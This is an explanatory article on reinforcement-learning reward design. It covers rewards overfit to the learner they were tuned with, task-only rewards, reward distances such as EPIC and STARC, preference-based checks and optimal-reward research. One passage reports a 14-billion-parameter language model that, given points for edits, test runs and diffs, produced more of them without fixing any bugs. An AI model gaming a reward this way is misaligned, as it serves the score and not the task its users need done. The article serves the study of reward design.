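# Reward functions that only work with the learning algorithm they were tuned against

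## What it means for a reward to depend on its learner

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program acts, receives a number, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring higher numbers. The program is called the agent, whatever it acts on is its environment, and the rule that produces the number is the reward function. A game-playing agent might receive 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. A simulated robot might receive a little at every step for moving forward. A language model often receives a reward only once, at the end of an answer, for instance from a test that checks whether its code works.

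Training produces a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, or state. A language model is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next piece of text. Training aims to maximize the return, which is the sum of rewards over time. Most algorithms give later rewards less weight by using a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, which makes the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, while with γ = 0.99 a reward a hundred steps away still gets more than a third of its full weight.

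The designer judges the finished agent by a task metric, such as games won or objects picked up. Using that metric as the reward often fails, because an agent that never succeeds receives only zeros and has nothing to learn from. So designers add rewards for progress along the way. This is called reward shaping, and it raises the question of how to find the right rewards.

### The tuning loop

Reward functions mostly come from trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, 92% of whom had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. Designers propose a reward, train a policy on it, inspect the behaviour, revise the reward, and repeat. This process is jokingly called "graduate student descent", according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods that hand the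 work to a language model.

The same paper describes one iteration of the loop for a simulated robot arm that has to press a button. A language model wrote eight reward functions, and the same algorithm, PPO, trained a policy on each for one million steps. The best policy succeeded in 89% of attempts and the worst in none. The method then kept the best policy's reward function and gave the language model statistics on that function's components during training, to use in revising it.

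Nothing in that turn measured a reward by itself. It measured what PPO, with particular settings and one million steps, made of each reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* writes the designer's problem as a formula in which this is plain to see:

R* ∈ arg max E[F(A(R))], taken over the candidate rewards R

Here A is the learning procedure, which turns a reward R into a policy. F is the policy's score on the task metric, and E is the average over random variation. R affects the score only through A, so a different R may score highest when A changes. The learner is everything inside A (the algorithm, its settings, the starting model and the training budget).

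Learners use a reward in different ways. Q-learning estimates the return that follows each action in each state, moves that estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action, and picks the action with the highest estimate. PPO (proximal policy optimization) changes the policy directly, in small steps, to make actions that brought a higher return than expected more likely. SAC (soft actor-critic) and TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) train a policy and an estimate of action values together, using each to improve the other. SAC also favours policies that keep some randomness.

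Learning algorithms also differ in the data they use. PPO is on-policy, meaning it learns only from data collected by the latest version of the policy. Q-learning, SAC and TD3 are off-policy and can reuse older experience. OpenAI's *Part 2*, a 2018 chapter of its online course, explains that direct policy optimization tends to be stable, while Q-learning needs less data when it works but can fail in more ways. An off-policy learner can therefore reuse a rare success many times, whereas PPO uses it for a few updates and discards it. This gives a designer using PPO more reason to add rewards that make success more common.

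### A corridor and two learners

In a simple example, a walker starts in a short corridor. An exit beside the start gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. In the other direction are cell A, then cell B, then a goal that gives a reward of 10 and also ends the episode. There are no other rewards, and the designer wants the walker to reach the goal.

A learner that looks one step ahead compares 1 for the exit with 0 for cell A, and takes the exit. The designer therefore adds a reward of 2 for entering A and 3 for entering B. The learner now chooses A over the exit (2 versus 1), then B over going back (3 versus 0), then the goal over returning to A (10 versus 2). It reaches the goal with a total of 15, so the tuning process accepts the reward.

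A learner that looks 100 steps ahead doesn't need this help, since 10 is more than 1 and it would walk to the goal under the original reward. But under the modified reward, the cells give reward on every entry, so stepping back and forth between them earns 5 every two steps. Doing this for 98 steps earns 245, and moving to the goal on the ninety-ninth brings the total to 255, compared with 15 for going straight there. If the learner replans after every step, it never moves to the goal, because it always has another 100 steps to plan for.

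Designers usually set how far ahead a learner looks with the discount factor γ. In the corridor, the original reward gives 10 for reaching the goal on the third step, which is worth 10γ² at the start. This exceeds the exit's reward of 1 once γ passes 0.32. With the added payments, a walker in cell B can get 10 by stepping to the goal or (2 + 3γ)/(1 − γ²) by shuttling back and forth forever. Shuttling is worth more once γ passes 0.76.

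| Discount factor | Exit and goal pay | Cells A and B pay as well |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.32 | takes the exit | reaches the goal |
| 0.32 to 0.76 | reaches the goal | reaches the goal |
| above 0.76 | reaches the goal | shuttles without end |

At γ = 0.99, a common setting, the shuttle has a discounted return of about 250 and the direct route just under 15. A designer who tuned at γ = 0.2 would find the extra rewards helpful, one who tuned at 0.9 would remove them, and one who tuned at 0.5 would see no difference.

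A similar difficulty arises with language models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an attempt to train a 14-billion-parameter model to repair bugs, with a reward only for a successful repair. The training method relied on differences in score within a group of attempts, but whole groups scored zero, so the model had nothing to learn from. Adding points for editing a file, running the tests and producing a diff (a record of changes to the code) created differences in score. The model then made more edits, test runs and diffs, but still did not fix the bugs. This is a worse result than in the corridor, where the rewards at least led the learner they were designed for to the goal.

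### The definition of an overfit reward

Booth and colleagues borrowed the term "overfitting" from supervised learning, where a model overfits if it does well on the data used to fit it and badly on fresh data. In their usage, a reward function overfits if it works well with the learners used to tune it and badly with others. They define a learning context as an algorithm, its settings, and an environment without its reward. When the environment is held fixed, contexts differ only in the learner, meaning the algorithm and its settings.

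Let D₁ be the learners that the designer tuned with, and D the wider set from which they come. Let M be the task metric, and write J(r, D) for the average of M over the behaviour of policies that the learners in D produce from reward r. Then r₁ is overfit to D₁ if there is some other reward r₂ such that

J(r₁, D₁) > J(r₂, D₁)

J(r₁, D) < J(r₂, D)

In words: r₁ gives better results than r₂ with the learners used in tuning, and worse results than r₂ over the wider set.

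Both lines use the task metric, so the 255 that the shuttling walker collects does not count. The definition is easy to meet because it requires only one rival r₂, and r₁ may lose to it by a small margin. The label alone therefore doesn't show how much a change of learner would hurt performance. But a reward with the highest average over D cannot be overfit by this definition, even if it fails completely with a particular learner.

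The corridor shows how much hangs on D. Score a policy 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 if it does not. Let r₁ be the reward with the extra payments and r₂ the original. With the one-step learner, r₁ scores 1 and r₂ scores 0, which satisfies the upper inequality. Now suppose a share p of the wider set looks one step ahead and everyone else looks 100 steps ahead. Then r₁ averages p and r₂ averages 1 − p, and r₁ is overfit exactly when p is below one half. If nine learners in ten are short-sighted, the payments are fine. If nine in ten are far-sighted, they are overfit. The corridor, the reward and the two learners are the same in both cases. (The metric matters a little too: scoring the exit as 1 and the goal as 10 moves the boundary from one half to 10/19.)

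Someone therefore has to decide which learners belong in D. An engineer who will train one robot with one algorithm has a D hardly larger than D₁, and if the two sets are equal, the inequalities contradict each other and no reward can be overfit. A public benchmark designer needs a larger D, because other people will use the reward, some of them with algorithms that do not exist yet. Booth and colleagues, who found in gridworld experiments that the ranking of rewards often changed with the learner, restricted their comparisons to learners that try to maximize return and are generally able to. Without a condition like this, a critic could make any reward look bad by filling D with learners that learn nothing.

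Very strong learners also distort the comparison between rewards, but less noticeably. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* deliberately uses a modest PPO setup for two of its robot benchmarks, because a stronger learner solves several of the tasks under almost any reasonable reward, which hides the differences between rewards. Such learners add the same amount to both rewards' scores, so if D is full of them, a badly fitted reward can look nearly as good as its rival.

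### Three other things that can look like overfitting

Reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings, and much of that sensitivity has nothing to do with the reward. If a learning rate ten times too high ruins training under both r₁ and r₂, the ranking of the two rewards may well stay the same. Overfitting requires that ranking to reverse when the learner changes, so detecting it takes at least two rewards and two learners. Finding that SAC does worse than PPO on one reward is not a test for overfitting, because SAC might do worse on that task with any reward.

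A reward can also score well by luck. J is an average over training runs, and a single run gives only one sample. The same reward and learner can produce a different policy under a different seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. A designer who tries fifty rewards once each and keeps the top scorer has therefore probably chosen it partly for its luck. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026), all three finalists from one automated search scored lower on fresh seeds. Repeating the run with the same learner and new seeds is enough to detect luck, but detecting overfitting requires changing the learner.

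A reward is invalid if its best policy is not a best policy for the task, so that even a perfect learner would do the wrong thing. Booth and colleagues test for this without running a learning algorithm. They use value iteration, which computes a near-optimal policy from a full description of the environment, once for the reward under test and once for a reward given only for the task itself. If the two policies score the same on the task metric, the reward is valid in that environment.

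Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give a simple example with three states: a waiting state with reward 0, a waypoint with reward −1, and a goal with a large reward M. After each visit to the goal, the agent returns to the waiting state, usually for a long time. The right policy is to keep moving through the waypoint to the goal. Suppose a designer gives a reward of M/20 for being at the waypoint because it leads to the goal. When M is large and the waits are long enough, the best policy under that reward is to reach the waypoint and stay. The average true reward of that policy is −1 per step, the lowest that any policy can get. This failure doesn't depend on any weakness in the learner, and a better learner would settle at the waypoint more reliably.

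A reward can be overfit without being invalid. For example, multiplying every reward by a hundred leaves the best policy unchanged, but Booth and colleagues suspect that large rewards combined with a high learning rate may keep training from converging in the time allowed. A reward can also be invalid without being overfit. A corridor reward given only at the exit is invalid, but it fails with every learner, so tuning would never have selected it. The rewards for A and B have both faults when γ is close to 1 and most learners in D are far-sighted. They looked good in tuning only because the one-step learner was too short-sighted to find the policy with the highest return. I expect this combination to be the dangerous one, because the learner's weakness hides the fault in the reward until somebody improves the learner.

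The discount factor makes the two faults harder to tell apart. Formally, γ is part of the problem and helps define which policy is best, but Booth and colleagues treat it as one more setting, noting that people usually choose it to make learning workable. Under the formal view, the payments for A and B are valid at γ = 0.7 and invalid at γ = 0.8. We can call a reward invalid for every learner only if we first fix γ as part of the task.

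### Where opinions divide

Views differ on whether the designer of the corridor did anything wrong. One view is that a reward should specify the task, so a reward that works only with certain learners is defective however well the tuned agent performs. Another is that a reward is a means of getting a limited learner to score well on the task metric, so fitting it to that learner's limits is good design. A third is that the fault lies in the kind of extra reward, not in the tuning. On this view, extra rewards are harmless if they cannot change the best policy. Potential-based shaping meets this condition by adding discounted differences of a function of the state, so the agent gains nothing by walking in circles.

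Much of this disagreement is about facts, such as how often a new algorithm or a new setting reverses the order of two rewards, and how large the reversals are when averaged over enough seeds. Another open question is whether a learner that trains longer, or starts out more capable, stops needing the guidance or discovers the shuttle. The third view also depends on whether a guarantee about the best policy is much use to a learner that never comes near it. The same questions apply to language models, where they concern starting models and rewards that are themselves trained networks. Which learners belong in D is not a question of fact in the same way, because it depends on who will use the reward and for how long.

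## The view that a reward should state the task and nothing else

On this view, the designer of the corridor should not have rewarded the walker for entering cells A and B, because the task was to reach the goal and those rewards describe a way of getting there. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, advise designers to use the reward to tell an agent "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved". In chess they would reward winning and not capturing pieces, because an agent rewarded for captures might learn to take pieces and lose the game. A designer who knows something about good play can put that knowledge into the agent's initial policy or its initial estimates of the return from each position.

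Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, found that researchers often ignore this advice. Of 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, 13 used rewards that covered ways of driving as well as results, such as staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Fuel cost is different because somebody does care about it. If it is weighted correctly, giving up some fuel economy to avoid a crash raises the total reward.

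The argument for this rule is that the environment and the reward define a problem, and a learning algorithm is one attempt at solving it. Changing the reward to suit one algorithm changes the problem, so a designer shouldn't tune a reward until PPO does well on it. Knox and colleagues allow trial and error in two cases. A designer can tune a shaping reward if it is kept separate from the true reward, because shaping is part of the solution. A designer can also change the reward after learning something about the task from watching an agent, such as that passengers mind hard braking, but only to reflect what was learned.

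Someone who wants one working robot can reject the view that a reward should state only the task, and treat the reward as another setting to tune, like the learning rate. The case for a task-only reward therefore depends on its practical benefits.

### Reading a reward before training on it

One benefit of a reward that states only the task is that people can review it without training anything. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* compares rewards for a walker that should cross a grid to a goal as quickly as possible. If every step gives −1, the return is minus the number of steps, so the fastest route has the highest return. If each step towards the goal gives 1 and other steps give 0, the return is the number of steps towards the goal, so the walker can increase it by backing away and approaching again. A third reward gives 0 for a step towards the goal and −1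 for any other step. Its best policy is correct only if the designer knows which steps lead to the goal and the goal doesn't move.

Knox and colleagues applied a similar check to published driving rewards. They compared the return from a drive that ends in a crash halfway with the return from leaving the car parked. They could calculate both for nine rewards, and seven of those gave the crash the higher return. It is easy to design such a reward by accident. If a car gets 1 point for each stretch of road and −1 for a crash, it earns 3 by driving four stretches and then crashing, but 0 by staying parked.

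A reward can pass that check and still accept too much risk. Suppose a completed drive returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. If a policy completes a share p of its drives and crashes in the rest, its average return is 10p − 50(1 − p), which is above 0 whenever p is above 5/6. Under this reward, driving beats staying parked even if almost one drive in six ends in a crash. None of the nine published rewards required driving as safe as that of a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have approved a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where this standard doesn't apply.)

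### Keeping the reward when the learner changes

A task stays the same when the learning algorithm changes. If a reward ranks behaviours as the designer does, a learner that gets more return from it also does better at the task. A designer could then replace PPO with SAC, or train for ten times as long, and keep the reward. This argument assumes that the new learner gets more return, but a reward can rank every behaviour correctly and still give a particular learner nothing to learn from.

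Supporters of this view can cite Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, whose 2000 paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* is about working out a reward from observed behaviour. They call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. They were comparing a reward with a policy, however. A policy copied from a human driver may fail on a different road, while a reward for safe arrival still applies there. This is a good reason to prefer rewards to copied behaviour, but it doesn't show that a task-only reward transfers better than a tuned one.

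### How a tuned reward distorts an ablation

In an ablation, researchers remove one component of a system, train again, and attribute the fall in score to the loss of that component. If they tuned the reward with the component in place, the fall also reflects a mismatch between that reward and the changed system.

Let F be the full system and F⁻ the system without the component. Let r be the reward tuned to F, and r⁻ the reward that the same effort would have produced for F⁻. With M for the score on the task metric,

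M(F, r) − M(F⁻, r) = [M(F, r) − M(F⁻, r⁻)] + [M(F⁻, r⁻) − M(F⁻, r)]

The left side is the ablation's reported result. The first bracket is the component's contribution when each system has a reward tuned to it. The second is the performance the reduced system loses by training on a reward tuned to the full system. If tuning helps at all, the second bracket is positive, and the ablation overstates the component's contribution.

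In the corridor, the second bracket can account for the whole effect. Suppose the component is heavy discounting, with γ = 0.2, and the designer tuned the payments for A and B at that value. The walker reaches the goal and scores 1. Removing the component returns γ to 0.99, and the walker then shuttles between the cells and scores 0. The ablation makes heavy discounting look essential only because the payments were tuned for it. A designer who had tuned the reward at γ = 0.99 would have dropped the payments, and the walker would have scored 1 there too.

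Comparisons between algorithms have the same problem. Knox and colleagues expect them to favour whichever algorithm the designer used for tuning. Research teams behind eight driving papers told them how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. The size of the distortion in published ablations is unknown, and Knox leaves the question open in his talk. A task-only reward would remove this source of bias, although learning rates and other settings tuned to the full system can bias an ablation in the same way. Researchers could also retune the reward for each variant with equal effort, which is fair but takes more work.

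### Exact solutions and reward distances

The usual way to test a reward is to train an agent on it and watch what the agent does. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out that a good reward can look bad if the algorithm fails to optimize it, and a bad reward can look good if its faults don't show in the test environment. For example, a user might prefer state A to B and B to C, while the reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A as long as it can, but if A becomes unreachable it goes to C, the state the user likes least.

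The value-iteration test that Booth and colleagues use avoids the first error but not the second, because its result holds only for the environment solved. In their user study, the task was to keep an agent fed in a gridworld where it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. According to Knox, 53% of the experts submitted rewards whose best policies did badly when food and water were 15 steps apart instead of 5. Solving an environment exactly also requires a full description of it and few enough states to compute with, which rules out most robots and all language models.

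Reward distances compare two reward functions without computing a policy. Gleave and colleagues introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which first removes any potential-based shaping. For a move from state s to state s′ by action a, it replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn at random. Such shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a move, for some function Φ of the state. Leaving s′ therefore costs Φ(s′) on average, apart from a constant. The first term in the bracket multiplies that cost by γ, which cancels the γΦ(s′) paid on arrival. The second term cancels the −Φ(s) in the same way, and the third removes constants.

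EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a broad sample of moves and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance ranges from 0 for rewards that differ only by scale and potential-based shaping to 1 for exact opposites.

The two corridor rewards are a hard test for EPIC. If each is treated as a function of the cell entered, and all five cells (exit, start, A, B and goal) are equally likely, the original reward is 1, 0, 0, 0, 10 and the modified one is 1, 0, 2, 3, 10. Their correlation is 0.95, so the distance between them is 0.16 for every γ. Yet the walker goes to the goal under both rewards at γ = 0.5, while at γ = 0.99 it moves back and forth between A and B forever under the modified one. EPIC doesn't account for this loop because it averages over all pairs of cells, including jumps that the corridor doesn't allow.

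EPIC comes with a guarantee that the loss from following the best policy for the wrong reward is at most the distance multiplied by 16K‖R‖/(1 − γ). Here ‖R‖ measures the size of the reward, and K is at least 1 and grows as the sample covers the relevant moves less well. At γ = 0.99 the multiplier is at least 1,600 times the size of the reward, so a distance of 0.16 gives a very weak guarantee.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by taking into account how the environment actually moves between states. It also starts by removing differences that cannot affect the ranking of policies. Besides potential-based shaping, these include changes that move reward among the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. It then rescales both rewards to a standard size and measures the distance between them. A small STARC distance guarantees a small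 worst-case loss, and a large one guarantees that some pair of policies will show a large loss. Under the paper's definition of loss, EPIC guarantees neither. In the paper's experiments, STARC also tracked the worst-case loss more closely than EPIC did.

A drawback of STARC distances is that each applies to only one environment. EPIC ignores the environment's transitions so that its result can apply to new environments. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that, as a result, EPIC queries trained reward networks on transitions unlike any in their training data, where their outputs are unreliable.

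Both distances also need a second reward to compare with. A designer can therefore use them to check a modified version of a trusted task reward, but not while still trying to write down the task.

### Using people's rankings

People who cannot write a reward can often say which of two drives was better. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, built the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient on such judgements. It measures how well a person's rankings of pairs of trajectories (records of single attempts) agree with the rankings based on the reward's returns. If the two agree on P pairs and disagree on Q, with no ties, the coefficient is (P − Q)/(P + Q), which ranges from −1 to 1.

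In the driving example, success returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and crashing returns −50. A gamble that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an average return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but most people would not. The reward matches people's preferences on the other five of the six pairs of options, which gives an agreement score of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

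Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps by asking 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for a version of the food-and-water gridworld. The better reward was the one whose agents scored higher on average across three algorithms and a range of settings, so a reward that suited only one learner had little advantage. Participants chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw a chart of the rankings as well. But the ranking came from the task metric itself, so it had none of the errors a real expert would make.

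Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, ran a study closer to real design work. Eleven practitioners set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, using one expert's judgements of video clips. All eleven could see the return their weights gave each clip, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, against 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because the groups were so small (the standard errors were 18 and 20 points). The task still took many revisions, averaging 44 with the coefficient and 50 without.

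This is still trial and error, but the designer tunes the reward to a person's judgements instead of a learner's results. Knox similarly recommends choosing the few outcomes that separate success from failure, adding them up with weights, and adjusting the weights until the reward ranks outcomes as the designer does. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) turns this into a method that starts from a written description of the task and fits the weights to people's preferences.

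The coefficient covers only the trajectories that somebody ranked. Suppose the corridor's designer compares the direct walk to the goal with the walk to the exit. At γ = 0.99 the modified reward ranks them correctly, so the coefficient is a perfect 1. If the designer also compares the direct walk with endless shuttling, which the reward ranks the wrong way round, the coefficient falls to 0. Muslimani and colleagues recommend including varied behaviour, which they got by partially training agents on different rewards. But a designer whose learners are all short-sighted may never get a shuttling trajectory to rank.

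### Treating the written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, starts from the assumption that the written reward will be wrong somewhere. It treats that reward as evidence about the goal, on the theory that the designer chose it because it gave good behaviour in the environments they had in mind. The probability that a designer with true goal r* writes reward r̃ is taken to be proportional to

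exp(β × the return, under r*, of the behaviour that r̃ produces in those environments)

where β measures how carefully the designer chose. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible goal. If a designer wrote a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt, and never thought about lava, the written reward is no evidence about lava either way. A cautious robot that meets lava can then go around it.

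The phrase "the behaviour that r̃ produces" is the weakness, because a reward produces behaviour only through a learner. The rewards for A and B lead the one-step walker to the goal but lead a far-sighted planner to shuttle, so whether they are evidence that the designer wanted the goal or the shuttling depends on which learner the calculation assumes. Interpreting a tuned reward correctly therefore requires knowing which learner the designer tuned it with.

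### When the task reward is too sparse

The main objection to this view is that many learners cannot learn from a reward that only states the task. The model whose attempted bug repairs all scored zero had a reward that stated the task well. None of the checks above would reveal this problem. The EPIC distance between a sparse reward and the same reward with potential-based shaping is 0, even if a given learner succeeds with one and makes no progress with the other.

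Driving has a version of this problem. If the penalty for crashing is as large as it should be, staying parked may be the best policy for a learner that still drives badly, and then it never improves. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. More generally, Knox advises writing the task reward first, keeping any shaping in a separate function, and plotting both returns during training. If the shaped return rises while the true return falls, the shaping is making the agent worse at the task.

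Sutton and Barto also add to the reward in one of their own agents. Dyna-Q builds a model of its environment and learns from both real and simulated moves. In one of their mazes, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps, but Dyna-Q never found it because its model still had a wall there. A modified version, Dyna-Q+, found the shortcut. When it simulates a move it has not actually tried for τ steps, it adds κ√τ to the reward, where κ is a small constant. This makes the agent more likely to choose moves it has not tried for a long time.

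Strictly speaking, this doesn't break their rule. The environment's reward is still r, and the bonus is added only in the agent's simulated practice, so it belongs to the learner. A critic can fairly answer that the agent's choices depend on the sum of the two, and that someone had to pick κ to suit this agent and this maze. Keeping the bonus in the learner is useful because whoever replaces Dyna-Q+ can discard the bonus and keep the task reward. But anyone who defends the bonus this way accepts that the numbers an agent learns from may have to suit that agent. Later in the book, Sutton and Barto go further and accept that an agent with limited time, information or computing power can sometimes get closer to its designer's goal by pursuing a different one.

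## The view that a reward should be fitted to the learner

Barto had already worked on this idea with two colleagues. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked why animals find activities such as play and exploration rewarding when evolution selects only for reproduction. Their answer was that a reward can serve a goal without resembling it. They wrote the search for such a reward as an optimization problem, which later papers call the optimal reward problem:

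R*_A = arg max E[F(h)], taken over the candidate rewards R

Here h is the history of learner A using reward R in an environment drawn at random from a chosen set, and F is the designer's score for that history. If F depends only on the final policy, this is the formula for the tuning loop. F can also depend on the whole history, so that a reward that speeds up learning scores higher because of the early gains.

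The best reward depends on the learner A, as it does in the tuning loop. Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that, if the task reward is among the candidates, the best reward never scores lower than the task reward with A. This guarantee follows from the definition of the best reward and applies only to A.

### Paying for water when only food counts

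Singh and colleagues tested the idea in a gridworld called Hungry-Thirsty, which Booth and colleagues later used in their user study. Walls divide its 36 cells into four rooms. Food is always available in one corner and water in another. Eating removes hunger for one step, but the agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Drinking removes thirst, which then returns with probability 0.1 at each step. The score is the number of steps without hunger, so drinking doesn't raise it directly.

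The researchers tried 3,240 rewards that depended only on hunger and thirst. Q-learning trained on each for lifetimes of 75,000 steps, and each reward's score came from the learning rate and exploration rate that suited it best. The highest-scoring reward was this one:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the upper row matters most. In that row, the agent gets 0.04 less reward per step when it is thirsty than when it is not. The lower row appears to favour thirst, but Singh and colleagues left it out of their analysis because the agent spends so little time there. Every reward that beat the best food-only reward also penalized thirst.

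The penalty helps because Q-learning passes value backwards one step at a time. If only eating is rewarded, drinking has no learned value until the learner has connected it to a meal several steps later. The corners are at least five moves apart, so an agent that has just drunk has at most a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of still being able to eat when it arrives. With the penalty, drinking improves the reward immediately.

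Performance also depended on the size of the penalty. It peaked at 0.04, and only a narrow range around that value beat the food-only rewards. Some other rewards kept the agent free of thirst for much longer, but they made this so attractive that the agent didn't eat often enough.

### When the best reward changes sign

Hungry-Thirsty shows that the best reward can differ from the task, but not that it changes with the learner. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) tested whether it does in another gridworld, where the agent can eat worms or use them as bait for fish. The designer values a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1. Eating worms is easy to learn, but to eat a fish, the agent has to pick up a worm and carry it across the grid without eating it.

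Sorg searched for the best reward function for Q-learning at run lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. The learner needed about 12,000 steps to learn to fish, and then more time to make up for the worms it had missed. At 25,000 steps, the best reward function rewarded worms and penalized fish, but at 26,000 it did the reverse. With the designer's values, fishing was worthwhile only in runs of about 40,000 steps or more, even after Sorg added the most helpful constant to those values.

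The reward for 25,000 steps is invalid in the sense defined earlier, because its best policy never eats a fish. It is also the best reward Sorg found for that run length. The penalty keeps the learner from spending time on a skill it won't be able to use for long enough to make learning it worthwhile.

Food eaten during learning counts towards the score, so run length isn't purely a property of the learner here, and the exploration rate is a cleaner test. A learner that takes more random actions is more likely to eat the worm on the way to the fish, and Sorg found that the switch to fishing came at longer run lengths for such learners. At some run lengths, therefore, two Q-learners that differ only in how often they act at random need rewards with opposite signs.

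### Making up for a learner's limits

Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010) that a designed reward can make up for a learner's limits, and that the right reward depends on those limits. Sorg's thesis compares this to the fear of snakes, an example from the economists Samuelson and Swinkels. People are bad at telling dangerous snakes from harmless ones, and finding out by experience can kill them, so fearing all snakes can be more useful than fearing only the dangerous ones.

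Their first experiment limited how far ahead a learner could plan. A bird lives in a grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When it eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The task reward is 1 per worm. A bird that plans three steps ahead and is six steps from the worm sees no reward for any action, so it moves at random.

The researchers added a bonus of 1 − 1/c for each action, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that state. Repeating an action immediately gives a bonus of 0, while repeating one from ten steps ago gives 0.9. This leads the bird to search the corridors systematically. They then chose the best weights for the worm reward and the search bonus separately at each planning depth.

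Looking eight steps ahead is enough for the bird to see the worm from anywhere. At planning depths of eight and nine, the task reward was the best. At depth zero the bird doesn't plan at all, so no reward could help. The added reward helped at depths in between, sometimes as much as planning two steps further ahead.

In the second experiment, the bird had no limit on how far ahead it could plan, but it couldn't see the worm until reaching it. It also couldn't remember which corridors it had just checked. The figures below are converted from average rates over runs of 200,000 steps.

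| Learner | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Limited, task reward | about 2 |
| Random movement | about 1,200 |
| Limited, best designed reward | about 14,900 |
| Remembers where it has looked, task reward | about 23,100 |

With the task reward, the bird did worse than if it had moved randomly, because the learner's model predicted food where it had found food before, so the bird got stuck. The designed reward gave more than six times as much weight to searching as to eating. It recovered most of the loss, but a better learner with the task reward still ate about 50% more worms.

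Sorg and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited learner, one that follows the best possible rule for choosing actions from everything seen so far, would gain nothing from a designed reward. Such a learner already gets the highest score with the task reward, and the possible gain shrinks as learners approach this ideal. An old designed reward can still harm a better learner, though. For example, an unlimited learner trained on Sorg's reward for 25,000 steps would reliably avoid fish.

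A designer can also correct some of a learner's limits by changing the learner instead of the reward. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, considered a planner whose only limit is that it doesn't look far enough ahead. Adding the true value of the future to the last state it considers corrects this completely, so no designed reward can do better. Designed rewards have an advantage when errors arise throughout the plan, for example because the planner estimates outcomes from a few random samples. In practice the true value of the future is unknown, and if it were known, little planning would be needed.

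### Adjusting the reward to the algorithm

Trying thousands of rewards, each with its own training run, is expensive. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, instead adjusted the reward while the learner was running. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, developed a related method, BARFI, for designers who have a task reward r_p and a rough idea of what might help, written as a second reward r_aux. The learner trains on a mixture of the two:

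r(s, a) = φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) r_p(s, a) + φ₃(s) r_aux(s, a)

The weights φ₂ and φ₃ can differ from state to state, and φ₁ is an extra reward term that the method can set freely. BARFI also sets the learner's discount factor.

After a warm-up on the plain sum of the two rewards, the method repeats four steps:

1. Train the learner on the current mixture until its policy settles.
2. Calculate how the settled policy would move if the weights changed slightly.
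3. Calculate how that movement would change the return under the task reward alone.
4. Change the weights in the direction that raises this return, and resume training from the settled policy.

The second step avoids retraining the learner for every possible change. Let θ be the numbers that define the policy, φ the weights, and Δ(θ, φ) the learner's average update. A settled policy is one where Δ = 0. After a small change in φ, the policy has to settle where Δ is zero again, which gives

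dθ/dφ = −(∂Δ/∂θ)⁻¹ ∂Δ/∂φ

The method also subtracts a small penalty for a high discount factor. This favours mixtures that work even for a short-sighted learner, and such mixtures usually give rewards soon after a good action.

Because Δ is the update of a particular algorithm, the weights can offset that algorithm's flaws. For example, many policy-gradient methods omit a factor of γᵗ from the exact gradient of the discounted return, which can lead to worse policies. Gupta and colleagues prove that some reward and discount factor make the flawed update equal to the exact one. They prove a similar result for learning from another policy's data without correcting for the difference between the two policies.

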